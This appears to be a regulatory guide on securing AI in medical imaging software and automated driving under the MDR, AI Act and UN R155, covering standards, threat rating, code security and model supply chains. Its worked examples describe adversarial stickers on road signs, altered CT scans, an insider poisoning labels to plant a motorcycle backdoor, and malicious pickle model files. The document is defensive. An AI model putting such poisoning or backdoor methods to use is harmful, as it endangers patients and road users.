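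DIN's project description, *prEN 18282* (2026), states that the standard excludes conventional cybersecurity and is not specific to any sector. A manufacturer could therefore comply fully and still have a default password on the hospital server. A sector-neutral standard is also unlikely to specify how many brain bleeds a model must detect while under attack. *Lost in Vagueness* criticises the planned AI standards for this lack of sector-specific detail and notes that the Commission itself recognised the need for specifications by sector in its request for the standards. A companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18228* (2026), covers risk management and was also at the enquiry stage in May.

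CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure in which, to save time, a draft that passes the enquiry skips the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry are left for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, its first edition could contain weaknesses that experts have already identified. Outsiders may also find it hard to see how the text was developed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness on 27 November 2026.

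The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. At the same pace, EN 18282 could give a presumption of conformity from about April 2027, well before the high-risk rules apply to devices in August 2028. But the Commission could find EN 18282 inadequate and refuse to cite it. The joint standards for the AI Act and sector laws will take longer because they are to build on standards the Commission has already cited.

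ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025) is a finished European standard with baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and the Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), lists "None" for it under directives or regulations. *EN 304 223* is an easy starting point for a small company because it is free to download, whereas DIN charges from €149.80 for the draft of EN 18282.

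IEC 81001-5-1, published in 2021, sets out security activities across the life of health software. The Commission has requested a version for harmonisation under the MDR, but notified bodies were still calling for a harmonised standard on device cybersecurity in 2026. The Commission extends the list of harmonised standards from time to time, so makers should check the current version in the Official Journal. RAPS's *Commission gives medtech companies 5 years to adapt to symbols standard* reports one such extension, with a five-year transition period. Even if IEC 81001-5-1 is not cited in the Official Journal, a notified body may well treat it as evidence of the state of the art.

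ISO/SAE 21434, also from 2021, covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles, including a method for rating risks. UN R155 mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's own staff should know, though carmakers often treat it as the regulation's companion. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, mainly unintentional errors. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must later confirm, convert or withdraw. ISO/IEC 27090 will give guidance on security threats to AI systems and was still a draft when CEN-CENELEC cited it in May 2026.

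| Document | Subject | Latest stage | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management for AI | Cited in October 2026 | Presumption, mainly for Article 17 |
| prEN 18282 | AI-specific cybersecurity | Draft, planned for January 2027 | None until the Commission cites it |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security for AI | Published in December 2025 | None |
| IEC 81001-5-1 | Security of health software | Published in 2021 | None unless cited under the MDR |
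| ISO/SAE 21434 | Vehicle cybersecurity engineering | Published in 2021 | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in vehicles | Published in December 2024 | None |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on threats to AI | Draft in May 2026 | None |

### Why the required level changes

A defence that passes every test before sale can still fail later as attacks improve. Suppose an attack on the CT model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts in 2028, and in 2030 researchers publish a new method that succeeds in 60 per cent. The unchanged software still finds as many bleeds on ordinary scans, but its security is no longer adequate. Annex 5 of UN R155 covers the same problem in cryptography, listing the use of "already or soon to be deprecated" algorithms as a threat.

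All three laws require manufacturers to keep reassessing their products. Under Annex I of the MDR, risk management must be continuous and regularly updated, and Article 83 requires manufacturers to use information from the market in that process. Article 9 of the AI Act contains a similar duty, and Article 72 adds a monitoring system that lets the manufacturer evaluate whether the product still meets the high-risk requirements, including Article 15. Neither the MDR nor the AI Act sets a fixed interval for retesting defences. Manufacturers of class IIb and III devices could sensibly retest them when they make the required yearly update to their safety report.

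UN R155 is more precise. Besides keeping its risk assessment current, the carmaker must report the results of its monitoring at least once a year and confirm that its mitigations are still effective. The authority verifies this information and can order the carmaker to correct a mitigation that no longer works. If the carmaker's response is insufficient, the authority may withdraw its CSMS certificate.

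When an attack defeats a safeguard, the maker has to reassess the risk and act if it has become unacceptable. If the safeguard still holds but someone publishes a stronger one, the maker has to consider the new one but may decline it with reasons, for example that it would delay urgent scans. Those reasons will become harder to defend as more developers adopt the new method successfully.

Makers still have these duties when they follow a cited standard. If an attack defeats a method the standard recommends, the presumption formally lasts until the Commission withdraws or restricts the citation, but the maker already knows about the risk and must deal with it. To keep standards from falling so far behind, *Lost in Vagueness* proposes pairing stable general standards with a repository of test methods that makers and researchers could update.

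### When no known defence fully works

None of these laws requires perfect security. CEN-CENELEC's draft lets a maker use another measure in place of a technique that is not reasonably attainable, if the technical documentation justifies the choice. The lack of a complete defence therefore does not bar a product from sale, but the maker must still take steps to secure it.

Article 9 of the AI Act and Annex I of the MDR set a similar order for reducing risk. The maker first reduces the risk through design as far as technically feasible, then adds protective measures for what is left, and finally informs and trains users. A warning in the instructions therefore cannot replace a feasible design change. The remaining risk must be acceptable, and under the MDR the maker weighs it against the benefit to patients.

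The maker must therefore try adding layers of protection first. If the CT model still misses some bleeds in altered scans, the maker can check where scans come from and rely on the radiologist's reading to limit the harm. That may well be enough for software that only reorders a list. But if a version of the software discharged patients without a radiologist, one altered scan could send someone home with an untreated bleed, and the maker would have to narrow the intended use to sorting the list. If the risk were still unacceptable, the product could not lawfully go on sale.

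The narrower use must match how hospitals actually use the software. If the maker sells it only for sorting but knows that hospitals skip the second reading at night, that practice is reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the maker must include it in the risk assessment.

UN R155 leads to much the same result for the motorway system, because the carmaker cannot rely on a listed mitigation that is insufficient. A special rule covers listed mitigations that are technically infeasible, but it applies only to vehicle types first approved before 1 July 2024, and their makers must still provide a substitute. Where the camera cannot reliably resist altered speed-limit signs, the carmaker could compare the camera's reading with a map or restrict the system to roads with reliable map data. The authority must refuse approval if the carmaker leaves an identified risk without proportionate protection.

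Layered defences can be less effective against an attacker than their separate failure rates suggest. Suppose an altered sign fools the camera in 40 per cent of attempts and the map comparison catches 95 per cent of ordinary misreadings. If the two failures were independent, the attack would succeed in 2 per cent of attempts (0.40 × 0.05). But an attacker can choose a construction zone where the map is out of date, and the success rate there could be close to 40 per cent.

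### A written justification for the CT software

Suppose the maker worries that someone on a hospital network will alter scans so that the software misses bleeds. It is considering whether to retrain the model on altered scans or install a small device beside the scanner that signs each scan, so that the software can detect later changes. The hospital network examines 10,000 patients a year, 500 of whom have a bleed.

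In the maker's tests, retraining lowers the attack success rate from 80 to 30 per cent. It also lowers the share of bleeds found on ordinary scans from 95 to 92 per cent, which means 15 more missed bleeds a year. Signing exposes every change made after the scan leaves the signing device, as long as the keys stay secret. However, 2 per cent of scans arrive without a valid signature for harmless reasons. Each year, the scans of about 10 patients with bleeds would therefore reach the radiologist unsorted, but with a warning that the software has not analysed them.

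| Entry | What the maker writes |
|---|---|
| Duty | MDR point 17.2 now; AI Act Article 15(5) from August 2028 |
| Threat | Alteration of scans between the scanner and the software |
| Performance to protect | Share of bleeds found, on ordinary and on altered scans |
| Options | Retraining on altered scans; signing scans at the scanner |
| Evidence | Both sets of test results, the attacker's assumed knowledge and access, and the procedure for protecting keys |
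| State of the art | Standards, drafts and research consulted, with versions and search terms |
| Decision | Signing; no retraining for now |
| Remaining risk | An attacker who controls the scanner or the signing device |
| Date and approval | 1 December 2026, with the names of the author and the approver |
| Next review | 1 December 2027, or earlier if a trigger occurs |

The evidence should include documents about procedures as well as test results. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* calls these two kinds of evidence "controls" and "tests" and treats them as complementary. For example, a test can show that the software rejects an altered scan, but showing who has access to the signing keys requires a control.

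A notified body will probably ask why the maker does not use both safeguards. The maker should answer that retraining would cause 15 additional missed bleeds a year in return for protection against someone who already controls the scanner or the signing device. Citing the expense of retraining would be a poor answer. The maker should also explain that if an attacker deletes the signatures, the scans would carry the warning and a sudden rise in unsigned scans would alert the hospital.

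These reasons determine the review triggers. The maker's main objection to retraining is that it reduces accuracy on ordinary scans, so the maker should reopen the decision if someone publishes a training method that avoids this. The other triggers are a successful attack on the signing scheme, a monthly share of unsigned scans above 4 per cent, a new type of scanner, and the citation of EN 18282 in the Official Journal. The file should name who watches for each one.

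## Analysing threats and rating their risk

The written justification for the CT software starts from a threat that its maker has already identified. Makers use a threat analysis to find such threats and decide which matter most. Carmakers usually follow ISO/SAE 21434, which calls the process threat analysis and risk assessment. Device makers include threat analysis in the risk management that the MDR requires.

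### From assets to remaining risk

The analyst begins by drawing a boundary around the function. Xie and Wang (2026), in *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles*, include every component that carries out the function, plus the outside interfaces through which an attacker could get in, even if the function never uses them. The rest of the work is much the same for cars and medical devices:

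1. List the assets, meaning everything whose manipulation could cause harm.
2. State who could reach each one.
3. Trace the path from the manipulation to physical harm.
4. Rate the harm and how easily the attack could succeed.
5. Choose a treatment.
6. Record the risk that remains, who accepted it and what would reopen the decision.

The AI Act does not supply a ready-made list of threats. Schnitzer and colleagues extracted 87 requirements from Articles 9 to 15 and found that only a minority directly address risk sources specific to AI. For the two example products, the first three steps might produce entries like these:

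| Asset | Who could reach it | Path to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Partner hospitals, data suppliers | False recordings teach the model to ignore stopped lorries, and the car does not brake |
| Labels | Labelling contractors | The model learns to pass small bleeds as normal, and patients wait |
| Weights | Training engineers, publishers of pre-trained models | The model overlooks motorcycles, and the car hits one |
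| Thresholds | Service technicians | The alarm threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and treatment starts late |
| Sensor streams | Anyone at the roadside or on the hospital network | The car reads a false speed limit and accelerates |
| Update keys | Release engineers, intruders on the signing server | Every car accepts a malicious update as genuine |

Several attack paths often lead to the same harm. In such cases, Xie and Wang apply the weakest-link principle, giving the threat the rating of its easiest path.

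Under ISO/SAE 21434, a maker can treat a risk by removing its source to avoid it, reducing it with countermeasures, sharing it through contracts or insurance, or retaining it. Insurance pays for a crash without preventing it, so for risks to life the choice is usually between avoiding and reducing. A maker that shares a risk, or retains it on the basis of assumptions, must record its reasons as a "cybersecurity claim", which it can then monitor.

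### How attack-potential scoring works

ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe how to rate feasibility, meaning how easily an attack could succeed, but it gives three example methods. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, show that two of them rate every attack requiring physical access as very low, however weak the product's defences are. The third, the attack-potential method, adds scores for five things the attacker needs:

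| Factor | Levels and scores |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0; 1 week 1; 1 month 4; 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

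A lower sum means an easier attack. Feasibility is high from 0 to 13 points, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24 and very low at 25 or more. Breier and Hou give the same scores as *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023). Xie and Wang's table has three months where the other two have one month, apparently a misprint. An analyst who used that table would give a two-month attack 4 points instead of 17.

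The analyst also rates the impact on road users in terms of safety, money, operation and privacy. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), the safety rating has to come from ISO 26262, the standard on accidental faults in vehicle electronics. A severe safety impact means life-threatening or fatal injuries. An example matrix in the standard, which Unger and colleagues reproduce, turns impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5:

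| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The result is very sensitive to the estimate of elapsed time, because the points jump from 4 to 17. Breier and Hou rated one hardware attack, in which an electromagnetic pulse disturbs the check of a car's software at start-up. The attack received all four feasibility ratings, depending on the attacker's access and whether someone had already published the procedure. They recommend rating an attack as if the attacker were repeating known work, because cars stay in service for well over a decade.

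Breier and Hou also caution that feasibility must be interpreted separately for sensor spoofing and supply-chain manipulation. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure the effort of attacking machine-learning models in automated vehicles and could not reduce it to a single value. A carmaker that applies the method to AI should therefore keep the five scores, the reason for each, and their sum in the file.

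### An altered road sign

Suppose someone puts stickers on a speed-limit sign in a construction zone, so that the motorway system reads 130 km/h instead of 80. The car accelerates towards workers and slower traffic, so the impact is rated severe. All scores in this example and the next are illustrative.

| Factor | First attacker | Follower with a published pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a day: 0 |
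| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Sum and feasibility | 14, medium | 1, high |
| Risk value | 4 | 5 |

If the first attacker needed two months instead of one, the sum would be 27, feasibility would be very low, and the risk value would fall from 4 to 2. A carmaker should not rely on that one estimate to justify leaving a sign attack untreated.

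Published ratings give a rough cross-check. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) applied ISO/SAE 21434 to 35 papers on attacks against vehicle cameras. It rated attacks with stickers and printed images as low to medium risk, often because the attacker needed detailed knowledge of the model or special equipment. It gave the highest value, 5, to two projector attacks that needed no knowledge of the model. These ratings reflect what the original researchers needed to carry out the attacks, so they compare better with the first attacker than with the follower. They also leave out elapsed time, the factor that matters most in this example.

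Comparing the camera's reading with a map would force an attacker to find a place where the map is out of date, which might change the window of opportunity from easy to moderate. That would add only 3 points, too few to change either rating. The comparison would still be worthwhile because it would stop the attack in most places. The score doesn't reflect this benefit because it measures only how hard the attack is where it works.

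Limiting the harm has a clearer effect on the rating. The carmaker could cap any speed increase at 20 km/h until a second source confirms the new limit. If tests showed that this reduced the impact from severe to major, the risk value would be 3 for the first attacker and 4 for the follower. The carmaker would record the remaining risk, which is a smaller increase in speed where the map is wrong.

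### An insider at a data supplier

An employee of the company that labels the road images wants the driving system to overlook motorcycles with a certain sticker on their luggage. The employee changes labels, and the carmaker trains the model on them and sends the poisoned model to the fleet in an update. A car then fails to brake for a motorcycle, so the impact is rated severe.

The insider opens the images every working day with an ordinary computer, which gives 1 point for the window of opportunity and 0 for equipment. How the carmaker checks deliveries is restricted information, worth 3 points. Without help, the insider might need expert skills and up to six months to find changes that survive training without attracting attention. AI tools could reduce either requirement or both:

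| Assumption | Time | Expertise | Other factors | Sum | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tools | 17 | 6 | 4 | 27 | Very low | 2 |
| Proficient skills are enough | 17 | 3 | 4 | 24 | Low | 3 |
| A month is enough | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14 | Medium | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | High | 5 |

ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, found a similar shift for an attack on a car's internal network. They simulated a small electric vehicle keeping its lane at 20 km/h. An attacker with confidential design data pushed it about 1.25 metres off course, more than the 0.9 metres to the edge of the lane. An attacker who had only recorded the network's normal traffic achieved the same. The attack with design data scored 21 points and a risk value of 3, while the attack without it scored 8 points and a risk value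 of 5. Of the 13 points' difference, 7 came from knowledge and 3 each from time and expertise.

No one can say precisely how much AI tools would help the insider, but the carmaker can determine which deliveries the question affects. The insider could have attacked labels that the carmaker received, checked and trained on last year only with the tools available then. For future deliveries, it is prudent to plan for the last row of the table, because the tools will probably improve during the contract. Anyone can attack a road sign, however, with the newest tools until the last car of the type is off the road.

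The choice of row also influences how closely the approval authority examines a risk. Under UN R155, the authority tests a sample of the security measures, and UNECE directs it to focus on risks that the manufacturer has rated as high, though not exclusively. A carmaker that records 27 points may therefore face few questions about its data suppliers.

### From a security weakness to patient harm

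The MDR and ISO 14971 both define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO 14971 divides the probability into two parts: P<sub>1</sub>, the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P<sub>2</sub>, the probability that the situation leads to harm. Multiplying them gives the probability of harm. For the CT software, the hazardous situation is a patient with a bleed waiting too far down the reading list.

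Several documents add security to this scheme. ISO/TR 24971, the guide to ISO 14971, has an annex on security, and the US standard AAMI SW96 applies the same sequence of steps to security risks. Team-NB proposes IEC 81001-5-1, which requires threat modelling during development, as the basis for a harmonised standard on device security.

Under MDCG 2019-16, the security analysis has its own methods but informs the safety analysis. If a security risk or security measure could affect safety, the manufacturer must also consider it in the safety analysis. Likewise, if a safety risk or safety measure could affect security, the manufacturer must consider it in the security analysis. For example, a screen that goes blank automatically protects patient data on a ward but could endanger a patient during an operation.

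In a hypothetical attack with illustrative figures, an intruder on the hospital network alters scans, and the software then misses 80 of every 100 bleeds instead of the usual 5. The radiologist reads three-quarters of the missed scans in time, but only a quarter on busy nights. A quarter of the patients whose scans are read late suffer lasting harm.

| Per 100 patients with bleeds | Ordinary use | Attack at random times | Attack on busy nights |
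|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the software | 5 | 80 | 80 |
| Read too late | 1.25 | 20 | 60 |
| Lasting harm | 0.3 | 5 | 15 |

The maker can support each of these steps with evidence, such as attack tests, the hospital's reading times and clinical studies of delayed treatment. It has no comparable evidence for how often someone will attempt the attack. It can still conclude that lasting harm to 5 to 15 patients per 100 is unacceptable for an attack that a capable intruder could carry out, and that it must reduce the risk.

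The maker chooses to sign scans at the scanner, as in the written justification, and must now check whether this measure could itself harm patients. Each year, roughly 10 patients with bleeds would have scans that arrive unsigned and go unsorted. At the ordinary rates of delay and harm, about 0.6 of them would suffer lasting harm. The maker can avoid most of this harm by placing unsigned scans at the top of the list. Only 200 scans a year, or about four a week, would arrive unsigned, so they would hardly delay other patients. An intruder who removed signatures from many scans could still fill the top of the list, and the maker should record that as part of the remaining risk.

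### Why past failures are a poor guide

A maker might try to estimate the missing probability from experience. If 1,000 hospitals have used the software for three years without a known attack, they have 3,000 hospital-years of experience. When an event has not occurred in n trials, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit on its probability at about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Here that gives at most about one attack per 1,000 hospital-years, which looks negligible beside the ordinary error rate.

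The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the rate stays constant and that someone would have noticed an attack. These assumptions are reasonable for a worn-out part, but attackers can use one published method against hundreds of hospitals in the same week, and a successful attack may look like an ordinary missed bleed. Three years without a known attack may mean only that nobody had a reason to try. The Medical Device Coordination Group's MDCG 2019-16 similarly contrasts the fairly stable number of safety hazards with a security situation that can change rapidly.

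Where a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of harm, ISO 14971 requires it to list the possible consequences and use them to evaluate and control the risk. Feasibility scores can help it decide which attacks to deal with first, but they measure the effort an attack requires. A "very low" score does not mean that an attack will be rare, because an insider with a grievance may be willing to spend six months on it.

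### Where analyses go wrong

A common error is to leave the training systems outside the boundary. Xie and Wang's worked example is a Bluetooth key, for which they list the controller's software, its messages and a log. That is adequate for a key. The same approach to the motorway system would list the camera, the fusion software and the update connection, but not the labelling platform or the store of road recordings, so the analysis would miss the insider. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) finds that standards such as ISO/SAE 21434 mainly target threats to systems and interfaces and do not fully standardise software supply chain security, so the analyst has to deliberately trace the model back to its data.

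Analysts also tend to assume that a person will catch the error. The driver of the motorway system may be reading when the car misreads a sign, and the system will not issue a takeover request if it does not detect the attack. The carmaker should therefore not lower the risk rating on the assumption that the driver will prevent this crash. If the maker of the CT software relies on the radiologist reading every scan within 30 minutes, it needs timings from real hospitals, including at night.

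Analysts should be equally cautious about automatic monitors. In ud din and Ahmed's simulation, the best monitor for each of four cruder attacks flagged 66 to 100 per cent of samples. For the attack built from recorded traffic, no monitor flagged more than 2.4 per cent, compared with a normal false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Under Breier and Hou's rule for hardware defences, the analyst gives no credit for resistance until the required evidence exists. This is a sensible rule that would work equally well for people and monitors.

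The third error is to count an attack once when it affects a whole fleet. Suppose 200,000 cars run the poisoned model, each drives 200 hours a year on motorways, and a car meets a motorcycle with the chosen sticker once in a million hours. A single car would have one encounter in 5,000 years, but the fleet drives 40 million hours a year and would have 40 encounters annually. The risk matrix does not show this difference, because "severe" is the highest impact whether one person could die or forty. The analyst should write the number of exposed vehicles or hospitals next to the risk value. Among attacks with the same value, the analyst should treat those that reach all the vehicles or hospitals through one dataset, model file or key before those that reach only one.

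## Writing secure code and controlling suppliers' components

After a manufacturer rates the threats to its product, its programmers and suppliers have to build the defences. For medical software, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (IEC 81001-5-1, 2021) covers this work. The standard is not yet harmonised under the MDR, and the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, gives 27 May 2028 as the planned date for this. Carmakers do the corresponding work under ISO/SAE 21434.

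### From requirements to release

The maker of the CT software has decided to have each scan signed at the scanner. Seven activities have to follow before this decision protects a patient.

*Security requirements* put the decision in a form that testers can check. The software must verify each scan's signature before analysing it, and must pass unsigned scans to the radiologist with a warning.

*Design in layers* limits what an attacker gains from a single flaw. For example, the program that reads incoming scans could run under an account that cannot change the model file or the alarm threshold, so an attacker who took over the program still could not replace the model.

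*Coding rules* prevent common mistakes. For example, a scan file includes the size of its image, and a program that uses this figure without checking it may reserve too little memory, so that the image data overwrites the program's instructions. RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device* therefore recommends validating all inputs. According to a summary by the tool vendor Perforce, the minimum practices in the standard's annex include avoiding banned functions and following a secure coding standard such as MISRA C or CERT C.

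In a *review*, a second programmer reads the code and traces it back to the design requirements. *Automated analysis* then searches all of it for known error patterns, either without running the program (static analysis) or while it runs (dynamic analysis). A report may contain no warnings only because someone switched the rules off, so an assessor should also ask for the tool's settings.

*Security testing* under IEC 81001-5-1 has four parts. For the CT software, a requirements test would send an unsigned scan and check that the warning appears. A threat mitigation test would alter a signed scan, and a vulnerability test would send malformed files and search for open network ports. In a penetration test, a specialist would try to reach the model file from the hospital network. The Johner Institute explains that the standard favours testers who are separate from the developers, in another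 team or at an outside firm.

For a *controlled release*, the maker resolves the findings, protects the files against later changes and restricts access to its signing keys.

| Activity | IEC 81001-5-1 | ISO/SAE 21434 | Record for the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | 5.2 | Clause 9 | Specification linking each requirement to a threat |
| Design in layers | 5.3, 5.4 | Clause 10 | Threat model, architecture diagrams, design review |
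| Coding rules | 5.5.1 | Clause 10 | Coding standard and justified exceptions |
| Review | 5.5.2 | Clause 10 | Reviewer, code version, findings and corrections |
| Automated analysis | Annex A.4 | Clause 10 | Tool version, settings and a decision on each warning |
| Security testing | 5.7 | Clauses 10, 11 | Test plan, results, penetration test report |
| Controlled release | 5.8 | Clause 6 | Approval, file fingerprints, remaining issues |

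Several of these records also appear in a similar table by Blue Goat Cyber, a company that tests medical devices. The standard is often abstract. According to the Johner Institute, it requires makers to document the "intended product security context" without explaining how. The institute suggests listing every neighbouring system that may connect to the product and every role that may interact with it.

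A carmaker must give the approval authority documents on its risk assessment, mitigations, tests and their results, and supply chain. UNECE requires the authority to refuse approval if the information or testing is insufficient. The documents must remain available for at least ten years after production ends. In the earlier example of a car built until 2034 and driven until 2055, that duty could end in 2044, so the carmaker should plan to keep its records longer.

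### How outsiders took control of a Jeep

In 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek attacked a Jeep Cherokee through an open port, a numbered entry point for network connections. A service in the entertainment unit accepted commands on that port without a password, and they could reach it remotely over the mobile network. The unit could not send messages to the brakes or steering by itself, but a second chip between the unit and the car's internal network accepted new software without checking a signature. The researchers loaded altered software onto that chip and could then send commands to driving functions.

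A port scan over the mobile connection would have found the open port, so security testing should have caught it. The unsigned software on the second chip was a design flaw that a design review should have found. Annex 5 of UN R155 now lists superfluous open ports as a threat. The Johner Institute also uses the example of an open port to explain continuous improvement under IEC 81001-5-1. The maker must close the port in the next update and also add port scans to its routine product checks.

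### What AI adds to ordinary software

Some *model files can run code* when a program opens them. Many developers save models in pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as numbers. Opening a pickle file from the internet can therefore run a stranger's code, and on a training server that code could reach the scans and labels. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has a restricted loading mode meant to prevent this. In 2025 its developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a crafted file run code even in that mode. They fixed it in version 2.6.

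The safetensors format avoids the problem because a file contains only a short description of each block of weights, followed by the numbers themselves, and has no place for instructions. A maker that needs a model supplied in pickle format can convert it once, on an isolated machine without patient data or keys, and keep only the converted file. The safetensors format does not protect against harmful weights, and the program that reads it can still have bugs.

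*Frameworks and graphics drivers* are large programs that the maker did not write. The driver needs particular attention because it runs with extensive privileges. IEC 81001-5-1 covers drivers, platforms and operating systems, a wider scope than is usual for safety, because an attacker can use parts of the system that have no medical function. RAPS's *Security Risk Management* adds that an imaging library may combine several open-source packages, each with its own vulnerabilities. The maker therefore needs a more detailed breakdown than the usual list of purchased software.

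*Notebooks and pipelines* often escape review. A notebook is a document in which a data scientist writes code, runs it piece by piece and sees each result. One wrong line can exclude all scans with small bleeds from training. NSF, a testing and certification organisation, points out that software for preparing data and training models falls outside IEC 62304, the standard for medical software development, because it never becomes part of the device. That leaves manufacturers to develop their own procedures.

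IEC 81001-5-1 has a clause on the security of the development environment, which a manufacturer can reasonably apply to its training servers. A practical rule is that data scientists may experiment in notebooks, but the training run for a release must start from reviewed code that nobody can edit by hand on the server. The server should record the data and code used and the weights produced.

A *third-party pre-trained model* may come in a file that runs code, and its publisher may have trained it in a notebook that nobody reviewed. Programmers cannot find errors by reading the weights, so the maker depends more on knowing where the model came from than it would with a software library.

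### One model file on its way to the car

A digital signature lets a recipient check that a file is unchanged and comes from the right sender. The sender computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the result. The camera model of the motorway driving system might pass through these stages:

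| Stage | What happens to the file | Signature verified |
|---|---|---|
| Training server | Server writes the weights in a safe format and signs the file | None yet |
| Model store | Store keeps the file | Training signature, on arrival |
| Conversion server | Server adapts the weights to the car's chip and signs the new file | Training signature, before conversion |
| Release server | Server adds a version number and signs with the release key | Conversion signature, after the final tests |
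| Update server | Server sends the package to cars | Release signature, before distribution |
| Car, installation | Update software stores the model | Release signature and version number |
| Car, start-up | Perception software loads the model | Release signature, on the data it loads |

Conversion is the easiest stage to overlook. Engineers usually round the model's weights to make it run faster, which changes almost every byte, so the signature from training no longer matches. If nobody links the converted file to the original, an intruder on the conversion server can substitute a different model and have it signed as genuine. The server should therefore sign a record containing the hashes of both files and the converter's version. A second, separate server could repeat the conversion and compare the results. The final tests must use the converted file because rounding can change the model's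 behaviour.

The release key needs the strongest protection because every car accepts its signatures. The carmaker can keep it in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key, and require two people to approve each use. The version number stops an attacker from installing an old AI model that has a valid signature and a known weakness, because the car rejects any version below the lowest one the carmaker still permits.

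*Secure boot* protects the software that checks the model's signature. The car's main chip holds a public key, or its hash, that nobody can change after manufacture. At start-up, the chip verifies the first program before running it. That program verifies the next one, and so on up to the perception software, which verifies the model. Without this chain, an attacker could replace the checking software without altering the model.

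*Run-time integrity checks* look for changes after the model has loaded. Suppose the model occupies 400 megabytes of memory, and a monitor compares one megabyte with its signed hash every 10 milliseconds. A full pass takes 4 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about 144 metres. Checking faster would take computing time from perception. These checks therefore supplement memory protection, which should stop other programs from changing the weights.

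The carmaker also has to decide what happens when a check fails. At start-up, the car can load a spare copy of the model or leave the motorway system switched off. During a journey, the system should issue a takeover request.

The CT software often runs on the hospital's server, so its maker may not control secure boot. The maker can specify secure boot in the installation instructions, and its software can still verify the model each time it loads. None of these checks detects a backdoor that was already in the model when the maker signed it.

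### What a software bill of materials can reveal

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the software components in a product. It normally gives each component's name, version and supplier, and the other components it depends on. The Cyber Resilience Act requires an SBOM but does not cover the CT software or the car. The MDR and UN R155 do not mention SBOMs. US law has required them for connected medical devices since 2023, so many device makers need one anyway.

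When someone reports a flaw in a library, a maker with a software bill of materials (SBOM) can find out within minutes which of its products contain that library. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2023) lists faster identification and better-informed development decisions among the benefits. Its earlier guidance also provides for makers to give device users the SBOM, so a hospital could run the same search. The two common SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also have fields for models and datasets.

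| Entry | Question it helps to answer | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Software library | Does a newly reported flaw affect this product? | Whether an attacker can reach the flawed function |
| Pre-trained model, with publisher and hash | Did a model that its publisher has withdrawn go into this release? | A backdoor in the weights |
| Dataset, with source, labelling company and hash | Which releases used labels from a compromised supplier? | Whether the labels are correct |

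Searching an SBOM finds only recorded components, so it will miss code that a supplier copied from another project without listing it. A hash proves that the maker used a particular copy of a dataset, which is useful after an incident, but it does not show whether that copy was clean. IMDRF advises makers to combine SBOMs with other risk management tools.

### What to ask of suppliers

The Johner Institute warns that suppliers are often small companies with little knowledge of software security, and that attackers know this. UNECE requires the approval authority to check that the carmaker has taken steps to "collect and verify" information through the supply chain, so a supplier's assurance that its work is secure is not enough. Suppliers also cannot refuse to share information just by citing trade secrets. They or the carmaker must give the authority enough information for its checks, and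 the authority must keep it confidential.

A contract with a data or model supplier should secure:

- the origin of the data or model, including subcontractors and pre-trained components
- a signature on every delivery, and a log of who changed which label
- untouched originals, stored for as long as the product is in use
- notice of break-ins and newly found flaws within a fixed number of hours
- notice before the supplier changes its tools, its subcontractors or the underlying model
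- access for the maker's auditors and for the notified body or approval authority
- the transfer of all these records if the contract ends or the supplier closes

In the earlier example of an employee who relabels motorcycles, the log would show which images that person worked on, and the carmaker could use the originals to label them again. The last item matters because a five-year labelling contract may end decades before the last car goes out of use.

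The publisher of a free model will not sign such a contract, so the manufacturer has to pin the exact version, record its hash, convert the file safely and test it more thoroughly itself. If the model's origin remains unclear, training a replacement may be cheaper than justifying the model's use to an assessor.

IEC 81001-5-1 also sorts components by who looks after them. The device maker delivers updates for *maintained* software and tells users about updates for *supported* software, such as a database that several hospital systems share and the hospital wants to update on its own. *Required* software, such as the driver for a discontinued graphics card, may come without updates or security notices. An official interpretation from 2025 confirms that the maker must manage the security risks of all three.

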